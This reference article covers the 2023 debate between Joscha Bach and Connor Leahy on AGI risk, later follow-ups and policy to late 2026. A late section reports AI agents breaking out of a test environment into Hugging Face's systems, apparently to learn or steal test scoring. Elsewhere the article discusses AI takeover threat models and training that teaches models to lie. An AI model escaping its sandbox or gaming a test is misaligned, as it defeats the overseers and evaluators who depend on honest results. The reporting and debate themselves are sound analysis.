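# The 2023 debate between Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy on AGI and AI risk

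## The debate, the two speakers and what they agreed on

In June 2023 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) hosted a debate on artificial general intelligence (AGI) between Joscha Bach, a German cognitive scientist, and Connor Leahy, a German-American AI researcher who then ran the AI safety company Conjecture. AGI is AI that can do all the intellectual work people can do, or more. Both men expected it to arrive, but they disagreed about whether anyone could control how it arrived and what values it should have.

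Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values it ought to pursue, and the speakers disagreed about which ones those are. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A crux is a claim that a person's wider view depends on, so changing their mind about the claim would also change the wider view. Two people can argue at length over points that are cruxes for neither of them, and settling those points would leave both of their wider views unchanged.

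### The recording and its follow-up

Tim Scarfe hosted the conversation. The live version had poor sound, and the show apologised for this when it released a better version, MLST's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy [HQ VERSION]* (2023), on 19 June. The podcast release, MLST's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy on AI risk* (2023), came a day later. It runs for 1 hour 31 minutes, and Bach's audio is weak for the first ten minutes.

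Public warnings about AI had multiplied that spring. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its hundreds of signatories included the heads of major AI companies. Leahy signed both the letter and the statement. On 22 June, three days after the improved recording appeared, four AI researchers debated in a sold-out Toronto hall whether AI research poses an existential threat. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued that it does, against Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell.

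The main source for Bach's replies to Leahy is a later interview on the podcast The Inside View, *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*. The host, Michaël Trazzi, had already interviewed Leahy. He found the debate "quite short" and wanted to continue it in more depth. He and Bach recorded for over three hours in a group house in Berkeley. They probably met in late summer 2023, because they began by discussing *Barbie* and *Oppenheimer*, which had opened in July, and Trazzi said the debate was "maybe a few months ago". Trazzi read one of Leahy's speeches aloud because Bach had not really answered it in the debate, then pressed Bach on death, regulation and where moral values come from.

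Leahy was not there to respond, so the interview is much better evidence of Bach's views than of Leahy's. At one point Bach summed up Leahy's case as not wanting himself or his mother to die, "full stop". Trazzi objected that Leahy had offered this only as the simplest moral truth he cares about. Trazzi argued throughout for slowing AI down at least somewhat, so he was not a neutral interviewer either.

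### The speakers

Bach was born in Weimar in 1973 and earned his doctorate at Osnabrück. His early work was on cognitive architectures, which are computer models of how the parts of a mind work together to produce behaviour. His own architecture, MicroPsi, models agents whose actions depend jointly on their perception, emotions and goals. He set out the principles behind such models in the book *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence*. He later worked at the MIT Media Lab and the AI Foundation. He was a principal researcher at Intel when the company interviewed him about machine consciousness in July 2022. He was also a research fellow at the Thistledown Foundation, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Joscha Bach on Synthetic Intelligence*.

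Bach thinks of consciousness as something like software. In his view, a physical system cannot be conscious, but a simulation it runs can be. This partly explains why he is relaxed about minds without bodies like ours. He told Trazzi that people are already "uploaded", but onto a monkey brain, which he considers a poor substrate.

In 2025 the California Institute for Machine Consciousness listed Bach as its executive director, his latest known post. That November a committee of the US House of Representatives released emails from 2016 between Bach and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, who had funded Bach's research. Bach's emails included racist and sexist remarks, and the company Liquid AI ended its collaboration with him. That month Bach wrote that ethnicity does not cause cognitive differences and that the private discussion had been scientifically untenable.

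Leahy came to AI risk by building language models. In 2019, as a student, he built a setup in his dormitory room to train a model similar to GPT-2, whose full version OpenAI had at first withheld. The next year he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that began on the chat platform Discord and aimed to make an open version of GPT-3. Its GPT-J-6B was the world's largest open-source model of that type when it came out in 2021. Bach cited this history to argue against the idea that only a few rich laboratories can build such systems. He told Trazzi that Leahy, as a student in Munich, had realised he could do GPT-3 himself and found enough spare cloud credits to get somewhere near it.

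Leahy co-founded Conjecture in March 2022 to work on alignment and led it until 2026. In March 2026 he announced that the project was ending and that he was joining the nonprofit ControlAI, where he is now US director. ControlAI campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people (ControlAI, *Superintelligent AI*). Leahy has since argued that an outright ban may be the safest path (Modern CTO, *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*). In the 2023 debate he took the milder position that regulation faced difficulties but was worth exploring.

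### The conversation in order

MLST divides the recording into twelve chapters. The chapter on different perspectives on AGI starts at 2:54, after the introduction. In it, Bach said that he expected AGI and found it one of the most exciting developments in the history of philosophy and science. He then discussed other people's opinions, which he thought groups often form out of their own internal dynamics and incentives. At 10:16 he was almost certainly describing one of those groups when he voiced the fear that an AI with racist or sexist output would be extremely bad for society, because he complained to Trazzi that OpenAI had made its product worse to placate people with this concern.

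Leahy opened his case in the next chapter, on the importance of AGI (13:59), by saying that he did not want his mother, himself, the host or Bach to die. He said he was interested in his friends and family, not in the unfolding of "thermodynamic and efficient processes". He also described AGI as the latest step in a longer chain of dangers, and said that many of the arguments about it also apply to nuclear war.

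In the chapter on existential risks (23:24), Bach compared civilisation to an irresponsible child, playful and exploring, with no sense of duty to its own survival or to life on Earth. This led to a short chapter on coherence and coordination (36:21). Coherence is the degree to which a person, a society or a machine acts as one agent with consistent goals. Coordination means many parties keeping to a shared plan, even though each might gain by abandoning it. Leahy held that any intelligent species without coherence and coordination comes to a bad end: "By default, humanity ends in ruin." By "default" he meant what happens if nobody makes a special effort to change the course of events.

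The speakers spent three minutes on the possible futures of AGI (40:53) before the longest chapter, on coherence and alignment (44:08), which takes up more than a quarter of the recording. In that chapter, Leahy said he thought humanity would lose to one or more AGIs with more or less random values. If there were several, he thought competition among them would not protect people, because superintelligent systems would be coherent in a way that human societies are not and could cooperate against humans. He was impatient with fatalism about this, and said that anyone who really believed people have no control should "go spend time with your family until it's over".

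Bach thought global control of AI unrealistic. Regulation might deal with some concerns, in his view, but it would not stop progress.

The debate then moved to the role of values (1:08:32). According to MLST's summary, Bach argued that individuals determine their own values, so nobody can write a formal specification of "human values" for a machine to follow. Leahy answered that people can disagree about a lot and still share enough priorities to give alignment a target. In the same chapter they discussed free will, which Bach defined as an agent's representation that it is making a decision for the first time under uncertainty. He added that they did not have time to do the question justice.

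The speakers then spent under four minutes on merging with AI (1:18:33), which Bach took seriously because he thinks AGI may become part of everything, including human minds and bodies. They spent 52 seconds on the limits of alignment (1:22:14). When they discussed how far intelligence can scale (1:23:06), Leahy accepted that there are limits but doubted that AI would reach them before humanity was in danger, because even a modestly superhuman system with the wrong values could upset the existing order. In the closing statements (1:26:15), Bach said he was grateful to be alive at such a fascinating point in history. Leahy said he wanted the same outcomes as Bach but did not expect them to come about on their own.

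### What they agreed on

Bach said that AGI was "very likely going to happen in our lifetimes and quite possibly very soon". He told Trazzi that it could come any day or take 80 years, but that he leaned towards the next few years. Leahy was also concerned with the near term. *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), a Clearer Thinking interview with him released in the same week as the debate, discussed why existential risks from AI might arrive sooner rather than later.

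They also agreed that much of what people call intelligence lies outside the individual brain. Leahy located it in social networks, tools and culture, and concluded that "so much of what we consider human is not the brain". Bach went further, holding that general intelligence belongs to civilisations and that "people by themselves are not generally intelligent". He included himself, saying he could not have worked out the nature of language and representation in one lifetime without a thousand years of intellectual tradition behind him. This makes his use of the term AGI a little unclear. If a single human falls short of general intelligence, a machine that matches one human may also fall short, yet Bach was open to the argument that existing systems already qualified in some sense.

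Bach and Leahy took about equally bleak views of civilisation. Bach compared it to an irresponsible child, and Leahy thought it was headed for ruin by default. In the interview, Bach went further and compared humanity to locusts in swarming mode. A locust that held back would only leave more food for the others, so they all breed and eat as fast as they can, and all are worse off for years afterwards. Bach even said that "per default, we are dead". He thought the cause would be an unsustainable technological society, with or without AI, whereas Leahy thought it would chiefly be AI.

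Finally, both wanted to live alongside a benevolent AGI. Bach thought this was possible if humans and machines developed a shared purpose. Leahy said, "That would be awesome," and then, "I just think you don't get there by default." According to MLST's summary, both men expressed optimism about building beneficial AGI. This is true of Leahy only in that he thought a good outcome was possible; he also thought humanity was on course to miss it.

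Bach and Leahy differed on the odds of disaster, but their dispute did not depend on whether AGI is possible or close. Bach told Trazzi that an AGI wiping out humanity in a hostile act was possible but "not super likely". Much of the disagreement came from the different conclusions they drew from a shared premise, that civilisation is badly coordinated. Leahy wanted to fix this before AGI arrives, while Bach saw it as a reason to think that nobody can hold AGI back, and hoped that AI might itself supply some of the coherence that people lack.

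## Can the arrival of AGI be steered?

Leahy and Bach agreed that civilisation is badly coordinated, but they disagreed about whether people could coordinate well enough to delay AGI and whether a delay would do any good.

### Leahy's case

Leahy argued that any intelligent species that cannot coordinate, including humanity, ends in ruin by default, so his argument is not specific to AI. He left the reason unstated, but it is presumably that stronger technology lets one reckless party do more damage to everyone. Nuclear weapons were an earlier test of this kind, which humanity has so far survived, and AGI is the next.

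AGI is a harder test because the technology might have goals of its own. Leahy told Clearer Thinking that energy, intelligence and knowledge of one's surroundings help with almost any goal, so a very intelligent system will by default disempower any other intelligent beings in its way. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), he asked who would win if a more intelligent species wanted our resources.

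This assumes that developers will fail to give the system goals that leave room for people. Leahy supported this with examples of much weaker software. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 038* (2021), he described a change to Google Maps that sent heavy traffic through a quiet Los Angeles neighbourhood, which nobody at Google had intended. He thought it arrogant to expect to control a superhuman algorithm if people cannot control one that simple. Google could correct its mistake afterwards, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued that a mistake with superhuman intelligence kills you the first time, so you never get to learn from it. The host, Jim Rutt, had just read out this argument from a post that Leahy had shared.

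In the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (November 2024), Leahy blamed the race to build AGI on the system more than on the individuals in it. He argued that each lab has a reason to race because its rivals will continue if it stops. People who are worried enough to refuse leave, and those who worry least replace them. "No one wins a nuclear war and no one wins an AGI race," he said. He thought lab leaders who felt trapped should go to governments, the UN and the newspapers and beg for help in stopping everyone at once.

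Leahy was much less confident about the last step, that deliberate effort can change the default. In *All of Connor Leahy's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his posts on the forum LessWrong, he called regulation the most likely way to buy significant time. He favoured compute caps, legal limits on how much computation a developer may use to train a model. He thought AI was advancing on a double exponential, and that caps would at least reduce this to a single exponential driven by better software. He was not sure that any policy could stop the software improvements. Elsewhere in the comments he wrote, "I do not think we are going to make it", though he believed that people could steer AGI and that it was worth trying.

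### Bach's case

Bach told The Inside View that AGI was "pretty much certain" to happen, because the components already existed. Someone might connect a hundred copies of a language model, each working like a region of the brain, and reach AGI without training a larger model. To rule this out, governments would have to return to technology older than that of 2023, and perhaps outlaw powerful graphics chips. If they stopped work on large language models alone, researchers might turn to methods that, like the brain, need less data and hardware, which Bach thought could be even more dangerous.

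This is a problem for compute caps, which do little against a method that needs little computation. Trazzi accepted that a complete stop was impossible, but replied that slowing down somewhat, for example by banning graphics chips above a certain size, could still be good. Later, when Bach said that small groups of talented people could still start AI companies, Trazzi objected that the leading systems were getting more expensive. He put a single training run at about $100 million and expected the cost to keep rising. Bach answered that this was the budget of a major Hollywood film and that investors were eager to pay. That may show that newcomers can enter the race, but it does not show that governments could not find them, since film studios with similar budgets are easy to find.

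Bach thought people could still influence who built AGI and in what circumstances. He wanted research on small conscious systems, perhaps with the intelligence of a cat, under safety protocols like those in biotechnology. He said that the default was "stupid AI" that follows its script and may be hard to stop. When Trazzi read out Leahy's remark that a well-aligned AGI in every pocket would not come about by magic, Bach agreed that somebody would have to build it. So he and Leahy agreed that people could shape AGI, but disagreed about whether anyone could delay it. Bach thought delay was impossible and did not want it anyway, saying that AI research was "still too slow".

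Bach was in a hurry because he doubted that people could sustain advanced technology for many more decades. If the boom of 2023 gave way to another AI winter, a period when funding and interest dry up, he thought humanity might have lost its last chance to build AGI. He thought AGI might also help with the underlying problem. If everyone making a purchase or a business decision could ask an AI how their choice would affect the rest of the planet, humanity might begin to act coherently.

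### Nuclear weapons, locusts and photosynthesis

Leahy and Bach drew opposite lessons from nuclear weapons. Bach argued that once the bomb was possible, the leading powers had to build it, and no contract between them could have prevented that. In his view, non-proliferation only meant that countries with the bomb stopped others from getting it. He cited Ukraine, which gave up the weapons on its territory and was later invaded by Russia. (Bach called the agreement the Belgrade Accord. He meant the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, which gave Ukraine assurances but no promise of military defence.) He expected the same logic to hold for AGI, because if a rival with AGI could control the world, every major power has a reason to try to build it first. He also credited nuclear weapons with preventing a third world war, so he did not see that race as purely a disaster.

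The history supports Leahy slightly more than Bach allowed, because the United States and the Soviet Union later agreed to limit their arsenals and then to cut them. But they did this after building the weapons. Leahy wants countries to agree not to build superintelligence, at least until they know how to control it, and the nuclear powers set no precedent for that.

Leahy's best answer came later. Ashby (2026), in *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*, reports him as saying that superintelligence is an adversary, not a weapon or a tool, and will destroy any nation that builds it. If he is right, a country that cheated on a superintelligence treaty would get nothing it wanted, whereas cheating on a nuclear treaty gives a country weapons it controls. A superintelligence treaty should therefore be easier to keep, provided that governments believe Leahy. One powerful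 government that thought it could control superintelligence might be enough to restart the race.

Bach's comparison of humanity to swarming locusts describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by being selfish but all of them lose when everyone is. AI labs and countries could be in the same position. Later in the interview, Bach described a standard solution. Drivers would each like to speed, but they pay taxes for police to punish speeding, and on average everyone arrives sooner. Bach did not object to enforcement as such, but he did not believe that anyone could enforce a limit on AI across the whole world.

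Bach's other comparison was with photosynthesis. He asked Trazzi to imagine an intelligent microbe, before photosynthesis existed, learning that some of its neighbours were experimenting with photosynthesis. The microbe might want to delay the change for a few billion years because it would displace many of its kind. But without photosynthesis there would have been no animals or people. Bach added that the older forms of life did not die out and still live around undersea vents.

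Trazzi liked the analogy but thought it failed once he put odds on it, because the microbes would not press the button if there were a 10% chance of the transformation and a 90% chance that everyone would die. Bach replied by talking about the forest of Fangorn in *The Lord of the Rings* and then about humans as parasites on the living planet, but he never returned to the odds.

Trazzi was right to press this. We already know that photosynthesis turned out well, at least for us. It shows how much can be lost by delaying something that succeeds, but not how likely AGI is to succeed. Bach did call a positive outcome "likely", but he would not go further. Asked for the chance that half of humanity would die within 50 years from causes other than AI, he said, "I cannot put any numbers on this." Asked for his probability of doom, he said it was one on a long enough timescale. He had a reasonable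 excuse, since so many factors interact that 50-year forecasts are usually terrible. Still, anyone deciding whether to delay AGI has to rely on some estimate of these odds, even if they don't state it.

### Delay and regulation

Bach asked, "Whenever does anything get better when you delay it?" He argued that slower research would not have made cars safe, and that they would have come later and been worse. If governments had slowed the internet, he said, regulators would have had time to demand something like a drug-approval process for every new platform. In his view, the useful internet laws came in response to things that had gone wrong. When Trazzi offered the Cuban missile crisis as a case where waiting helped, Bach replied that nothing had been delayed, because nobody had planned a war.

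Cars and the internet are favourable examples for Bach, because people survived the early failures and could learn from them. He allowed that AI might be the first technology for which this approach goes badly, but said that would surprise him. Leahy thinks AI is that technology, and if he is right, we can learn little from earlier technologies about whether to delay it.

Bach also thought regulators had the wrong incentives, and so would block useful AI and leave dangerous AI alone. His example was the GDPR, the European data protection law. Its most visible result was the cookie banner, which does nothing to stop companies from leaking data. He feared that the European Union's planned AI law would stop AI from modelling emotions, even to help people monitor their own mental states. The final law prohibits emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and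 safety purposes.

Bach argued more convincingly that preventing harm can also mean losing benefits. Companies employ red teams to look for ways their products could do harm, and he wanted them to have green teams too, to look for the benefits people lose when a company holds something back. He told Trazzi about a sick dog whose owner got a correct diagnosis from an early version of ChatGPT after vets had failed to find one. He complained that later versions refused to answer such questions.

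Bach said that if he were president, he would require every new law to come with a measure of success and a deadline. A law that missed its target would lapse automatically. This could work well for a law against deepfake fraud, where officials can count the cases. It is much harder to apply to extinction, because no extinction would occur whether the law had worked or had never been needed. Legislators could check whether any lab had exceeded a compute cap, but that would measure compliance rather than safety. Bach thought that if nobody could name a good measure, it might be too early to legislate. In Leahy's view, waiting for measurable harm could mean acting too late.

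### When would a delay pay?

A simple calculation, which is this reference's own, helps to locate the disagreement. Let p0 be the chance of a good outcome if AGI arrives now, and p1 the chance if it arrives after a delay of T years. Let h be the chance each year that civilisation collapses for some other reason. Civilisation gets through the delay with probability (1−h)^T, so delay pays when

p1(1−h)^T > p0, or equivalently h < 1 − (p0/p1)^(1/T).

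| Chance now (p0) | Chance after delay (p1) | Delay (T) | Delay pays if h is below about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 10 years | 1.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 10 years | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 years | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 30 years | 0.6% |

Bach disputes every term, since he thinks p0 is fairly high, doubts that p1 would be any higher, and thinks h is substantial. Leahy thinks p0 is low and that more time for research would raise p1. The third row uses the odds from Trazzi's objection. With a starting chance of only 10%, delay is worthwhile even if civilisation is at serious risk of collapse.

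Bach's case against delay depends at least as much on his optimism about AGI as on his pessimism about civilisation. If his "decades" mean an even chance of collapse within 50 years, the risk is about 1.4% a year, and a ten-year delay would still be worthwhile in the first row, though not in the second. His case also depends on treating collapse as final. Bach himself said that he expected the end of technological civilisation, not necessarily of the species, and if the survivors could rebuild, the expected loss from waiting would be smaller.

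Long delays are harder to justify. In one of his forum comments, Leahy imagined what he would do about AGI with an infinite budget and 200 years. Even if a 200-year delay made success certain, it would beat a starting chance of 0.5 only if h were below about 0.35%, and a starting chance of 0.1 only if h were below about 1.1%. This is awkward for Leahy, because his own view that uncoordinated species ruin themselves implies that h is not negligible.

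Then there is enforcement. Suppose the delay holds with probability q, and that otherwise AGI arrives anyway, with a chance pf of going well. Delay now pays when

q·p1(1−h)^T + (1−q)·pf > p0.

If a failed delay leaves the odds unchanged, so that pf equals p0, weak enforcement makes the benefit smaller but does not turn it into a loss. But pf would fall below p0 if careful developers obeyed the delay while careless ones carried on. In the first row, with h at 0.5% and pf at 0.4, the delay would then need at least a 59% chance of holding to avoid a loss. Bach's doubts about global control weaken Leahy's case most in this scenario.

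Leahy's own organisation, ControlAI, does not seem to think the odds of a ban are good either. According to an AI-written profile published alongside the transcript of The Jim Rutt Show interview, ControlAI estimates that $50 million would buy a 10% chance of a global ban on superintelligence, and $500 million a 40% chance. The profile is a weak source, and the estimates don't cover whether a ban would last. A campaign that fails before any ban takes effect does not make careful developers stop, so it should do less harm than a ban that takes effect and later fails.

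### What happened in 2025 and 2026

By mid-2026 Leahy was proposing much more than compute caps. He told Modern CTO that attempting to build superintelligence should be a crime, like attempting to build a nuclear bomb. He also wanted governments to regulate its precursors, above all AI systems that build better AI systems, and the United States and China to verify each other's compliance. ControlAI took its definition of superintelligence from a US Senate bill. As Leahy summarised it, the term covers autonomous software that could threaten the existence of the US government. He admitted that this was broad, but argued for stopping anyway, as a driver heading towards a cliff in fog should stop if they do not know where the edge is. Labs would still need to know what a criminal law prohibits, so regulators would probably have to rely mainly on the rules on precursors.

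Enforcement had also become harder. Leahy wrote in a forum comment that only American companies had been fueling the race two years earlier, and that others had since joined. He meant this as a criticism of the American companies, but it also supports Bach's doubts about global control.

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Ashby, Leahy described this as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. The evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar called for a permanent ban on superintelligence and cited recent hackings by "rogue" models, according to Slashdot's *Bernie Sanders Proposes Artificial Superintelligence Ban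 Amid Rogue AI Hackings* (2026). Days later, Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), by ControlAI's Miotti, urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. By early December neither country had enacted a ban.

This fits Bach's expectation that laws follow visible harm. It also fits Leahy's claim, made to Modern CTO before the break-in, that a shock changes policy only if campaigners already have bills and supporters in place.

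Leahy had argued that people who worried enough about AI would not stay at the leading labs. The AI industry has since shown more support for controlling the pace of AI development than his account would suggest. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Leahy had named Amodei in 2024 as someone who should be asking the president to stop the AI race.

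Amodei's proposals were still far short of a ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. He opposed a general pause. In the calculation above, with h at 1.8% and a starting chance of 0.5, a 90-day delay is worthwhile if it improves the odds by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Bach's worry about a fragile civilisation therefore has little force against a single short wait, although the risk from repeated waits would add up, and his worry about rivals who do not wait still applies.

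Opposition to the plan resembled Bach's complaint about incentives. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Trump told foreign leaders in November that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

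The same government had already used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it let return on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). This counts against the idea that governments cannot control frontier AI, at least when the company is within their borders. But the order restricted the use of finished models for less than three weeks and did not stop anyone from developing new ones.

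International efforts were at an earlier stage. In September, world leaders at the UN called for pacing and coordination. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Leahy had argued for years that governments should attempt this kind of coordination. Such an agreement would not answer Bach's objection unless signatories could verify each other's compliance.

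## What should an AGI be aligned with?

Even if governments learned to control the pace of AI, someone would still have to decide what values an AGI should have. Leahy wanted to start from what people already care about, but Bach thought aligning an AGI with people was the wrong goal.

### Leahy's appeal to family and friends

Leahy said that he did not want his mother, his friends or himself to die. The remark makes sense as a test for moral theories, though it could sound like a refusal to argue. Most of us are more certain that killing everyone we love would be bad than we are of any theory about entropy, evolution or the growth of intelligence. So if a theory implies that their deaths are acceptable because something more complex will replace them, we should reject the theory. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued against sceptics in much the same way, saying that he was surer he had hands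 than of any premise in their arguments.

Trazzi defended Leahy along these lines on The Inside View, saying that any moral theories people build will end up sharing some basics, such as not wanting pain. Bach replied that some people enjoy pain and that life without any might lose its meaning. Trazzi answered that they enjoy it only in some contexts. Bach's reply also doesn't address Leahy's main example, which was death, since people who enjoy pain do not usually want their mothers to die.

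Leahy's test can rule theories out, but it doesn't specify what to build, and his own example shows how hard that is. He told Clearer Thinking to imagine an AGI robot asked to fetch coffee as fast as possible. It would probably burst through a wall and run over the cats on its way to the machine. An AGI told only to keep people alive might be just as careless about everything else they value. Leahy hoped to find priorities that most people would endorse, according to MLST. A short list seems achievable, but it would leave a lot out, and fewer people would agree with a longer one.

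### Bach on values that change

Bach had written on Twitter that alignment cannot work if it treats moral values as constants, and that it has to refer to whatever generates those values as people respond to the world. Trazzi asked what generates them, and Bach answered with a scene from *Conan the Barbarian*. When Conan is asked what is best in life, he says it is to crush your enemies and hear their women lament. Bach thought this answer had "full integrity for a barbarian warrior", and that Genghis Khan had lived by something similar with great success. Such values would now be bad for the person who held them and for everyone else, so people have reason to adopt better ones. But Conan's values are human values too, so a machine aligned with "human values" would need some way to choose among them.

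According to Bach, people are born with tendencies that suited their ancestors, which their surroundings then reshape. He said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach* that mature adults come to see their values as instrumental, or ways of getting "a world that you like". He was less clear about how much choice people have in their values. In the debate he held that individuals determine their own values, but he told Trazzi that most people's values are not the result of their own choice. He may have meant that people can choose their values but rarely do, because choosing well takes more wisdom than most people have, and he did not claim to have enough himself.

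*Position Paper* (2025), on what to expect from AGI agents, supports Bach's doubts about a formal specification. It argues that nobody can rigorously define a unique set of human values, and that an AGI should instead acquire a personal code of ethics and apply it to all its goals. This argument need not trouble Leahy much, because he wants an AGI that leaves his family alive, and many different codes of ethics would meet that requirement.

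Bach also worried about making today's values permanent. He thought it would be unethical to lock the world into "our primitive current state", and said that after a few hundred years he would find Yudkowsky's ideal world boring and disgusting. The same worry came up in *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, where Liron Shapira questioned Lumpenspace, a pseudonymous writer who would be content for AI to supersede us. Lumpenspace was glad that the australopithecines, our ape-like forerunners, had not managed to align us with their values. Shapira replied that morality can change without breaking down. He guessed that at least 20% of all the people who have ever lived would approve of modern life on the whole if they heard a full description of it, despite disliking parts of it. Given this distinction, Leahy can let future generations revise their values without having to welcome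 whatever replaces them.

### "You die, Joscha"

Leahy agreed that it would be good if everyone had a "pocket AGI" that was fully aligned with human values and deeply embedded in its owner's reasoning. But he said that somebody has to work out how to do this, and told Bach that "if you don't do that, you die."

When Trazzi read this out, Bach said that he expected to die within about 30 years anyway. He said that everyone is certain to die without AGI, but might not with it. Earlier in the interview he had called personal identity a fiction. He said that the brain makes up a story about a continuing person, but a new person wakes up each morning with the old one's memories, and that anyone who gives up the fiction loses the fear of death. He imagined people gradually moving out of their brains and into something better, through a much deeper form of the empathy they already have for each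 other.

This does not answer Leahy, who was talking about everyone dying, including people who have not made peace with death. Even if Bach is calm about his own death, he can't decide for others, such as Leahy's mother, that theirs is acceptable. His reply also fits badly with what he told Trazzi, that pleasure and work matter because they help to project agency into the future, for instance through children. He said that someone who wins by being mean and leaves nothing behind is like a tapeworm without offspring. On that view, human extinction would be far worse than Bach's death in old age, because it would end every family at once.

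Bach counts AIs as descendants. He had written that he did not want to die but wanted even more for "our mind children" to live. Asked whether he cared more about them than about his actual children, he said that he cared about all his children. He thought that in the best case people would gradually evolve into something so alien that they would no longer care about it, and he did not consider this bad. Leahy cares about particular people, and Bach cares at least as much about minds continuing in some form, so they would probably disagree here even if they agreed on every prediction. But Bach was describing gradual change in which the people alive today could live out their lives, which is much easier to defend than an AGI that kills them.

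Bach agreed that good AGI would take work. He thought plenty of people were panicking about AI or had lost hope, but that hardly anyone was studying how to make conscious AI that could share purposes with people. He called this the most important AI safety research in the world. He distrusted the usual method of training a model to follow rules by rewarding and penalising its answers. He said people lie either to gain an advantage or to escape punishment, and he thought this training taught models to lie for the second reason. He wanted AI that could "self-align" by working out for itself why an action is right.

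Trazzi replied that training always puts some pressure on a model, as upbringing does on a child, so someone has to choose the right pressure. Bach, a vegetarian since he was 14, said that he would not punish his children for eating meat but wanted them to understand what the choice implied. But he admitted that his nonviolent family depended on the parents' monopoly on violence, which they had used only once. Parents have that power while their children are small, and most children have absorbed some of their parents' values by the time they outgrow it, but the developers of an AGI might have much less time to instill values.

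### Bare preferences and a ten-dollar dog

The is–ought gap is the principle that facts alone do not imply what anyone should do. The fact that people commit murder, for example, does not make murder good. Bach accepted this but thought Leahy drew the wrong lesson from it by treating his own preferences as beyond question. "I steal because I like chocolate" does not justify stealing. If everyone simply had preferences, Bach said, only conflict and negotiation would be left. He added that preferences can change. Parents learn to want what their children need, including trips to the dentist that neither parent nor child would enjoy.

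Bach then said that every "ought" has to come from an "is", by which he meant the conditions of one's existence and the consequences of one's choices. Such facts help people decide how to reach a goal, but they do not supply the goal. Tooth decay, for example, is a reason to see the dentist only for someone who wants healthy teeth. Bach's own account of values as ways of getting "a world that you like" also rests on a preference. He is right that a preference needs some justification when acting on it harms others. But Leahy's preference is easier to justify than the chocolate thief's, because nearly everyone could accept a rule against killing one another's mothers, while shopkeepers have no reason to accept a rule that lets people steal chocolate.

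Trazzi offered Bach a hypothetical deal in which Trazzi would kill Bach's dog and erase the whole family's memory of ever having had one, and Bach would wake up the next morning with an extra $10. Bach refused. Trazzi took this as a sign that some values are close to universal, but one person's answer is weak evidence for that. The case is more useful as a test of Bach's theory. Nobody would grieve, the dog could not retaliate, and Bach would be slightly richer, so even long-term self-interest cannot explain his refusal. The natural explanation is that the dog's life matters to him, which is the kind of basic concern that Leahy started from.

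Trazzi also pointed out that Bach's everyday values, such as being good to his friends and family, were close to Leahy's. Bach agreed, but said that he also cared about cows, although they do not care about him. He would eat them if he had to, and he had no rational argument that anyone else should spare them. This is uncomfortable if a superintelligent AGI would relate to people roughly as people relate to cows. We would want it to spare us, as Bach chose at 14 to spare cows, but he has no rational argument that it should.

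### The longest game

Bach thought people were too short-lived, selfish and stupid for an AGI to be aligned with them. He wanted it to align with the agent that plays the longest game. He explained the idea on the Lex Fridman Podcast by comparing a cancer with the body it grows in. The cancer plays a shorter game, because it usually destroys the body it needs and dies with it. The longest game is to hold off entropy, the tendency toward disorder, for as long as possible. Bach, borrowing from Thomas Aquinas, calls the best possible agent God. By this he means something that people bring into being through their actions when they make the best decisions, rather than a supernatural person.

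Bach suggested that people decide how to act by imagining that they will be around for eternity and have to face one another the whole time. He supported this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same players meet repeatedly and can punish past betrayals. In an infinite game, he said, "you should basically never defect." Trazzi objected that human lives are finite, so he might gain by betraying Bach in his last months. Bach answered that the gains would be pointless if they led to nothing afterwards.

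Neither man put numbers on the game, but the usual textbook payoffs show how far the argument goes. Each round, two players who cooperate get 3 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let d be the weight that a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is below 1 and covers both patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Cooperating is worth 3/(1−d) in total, while defecting is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good when

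3/(1−d) ≥ 5 + d/(1−d), or equivalently d ≥ 0.5.

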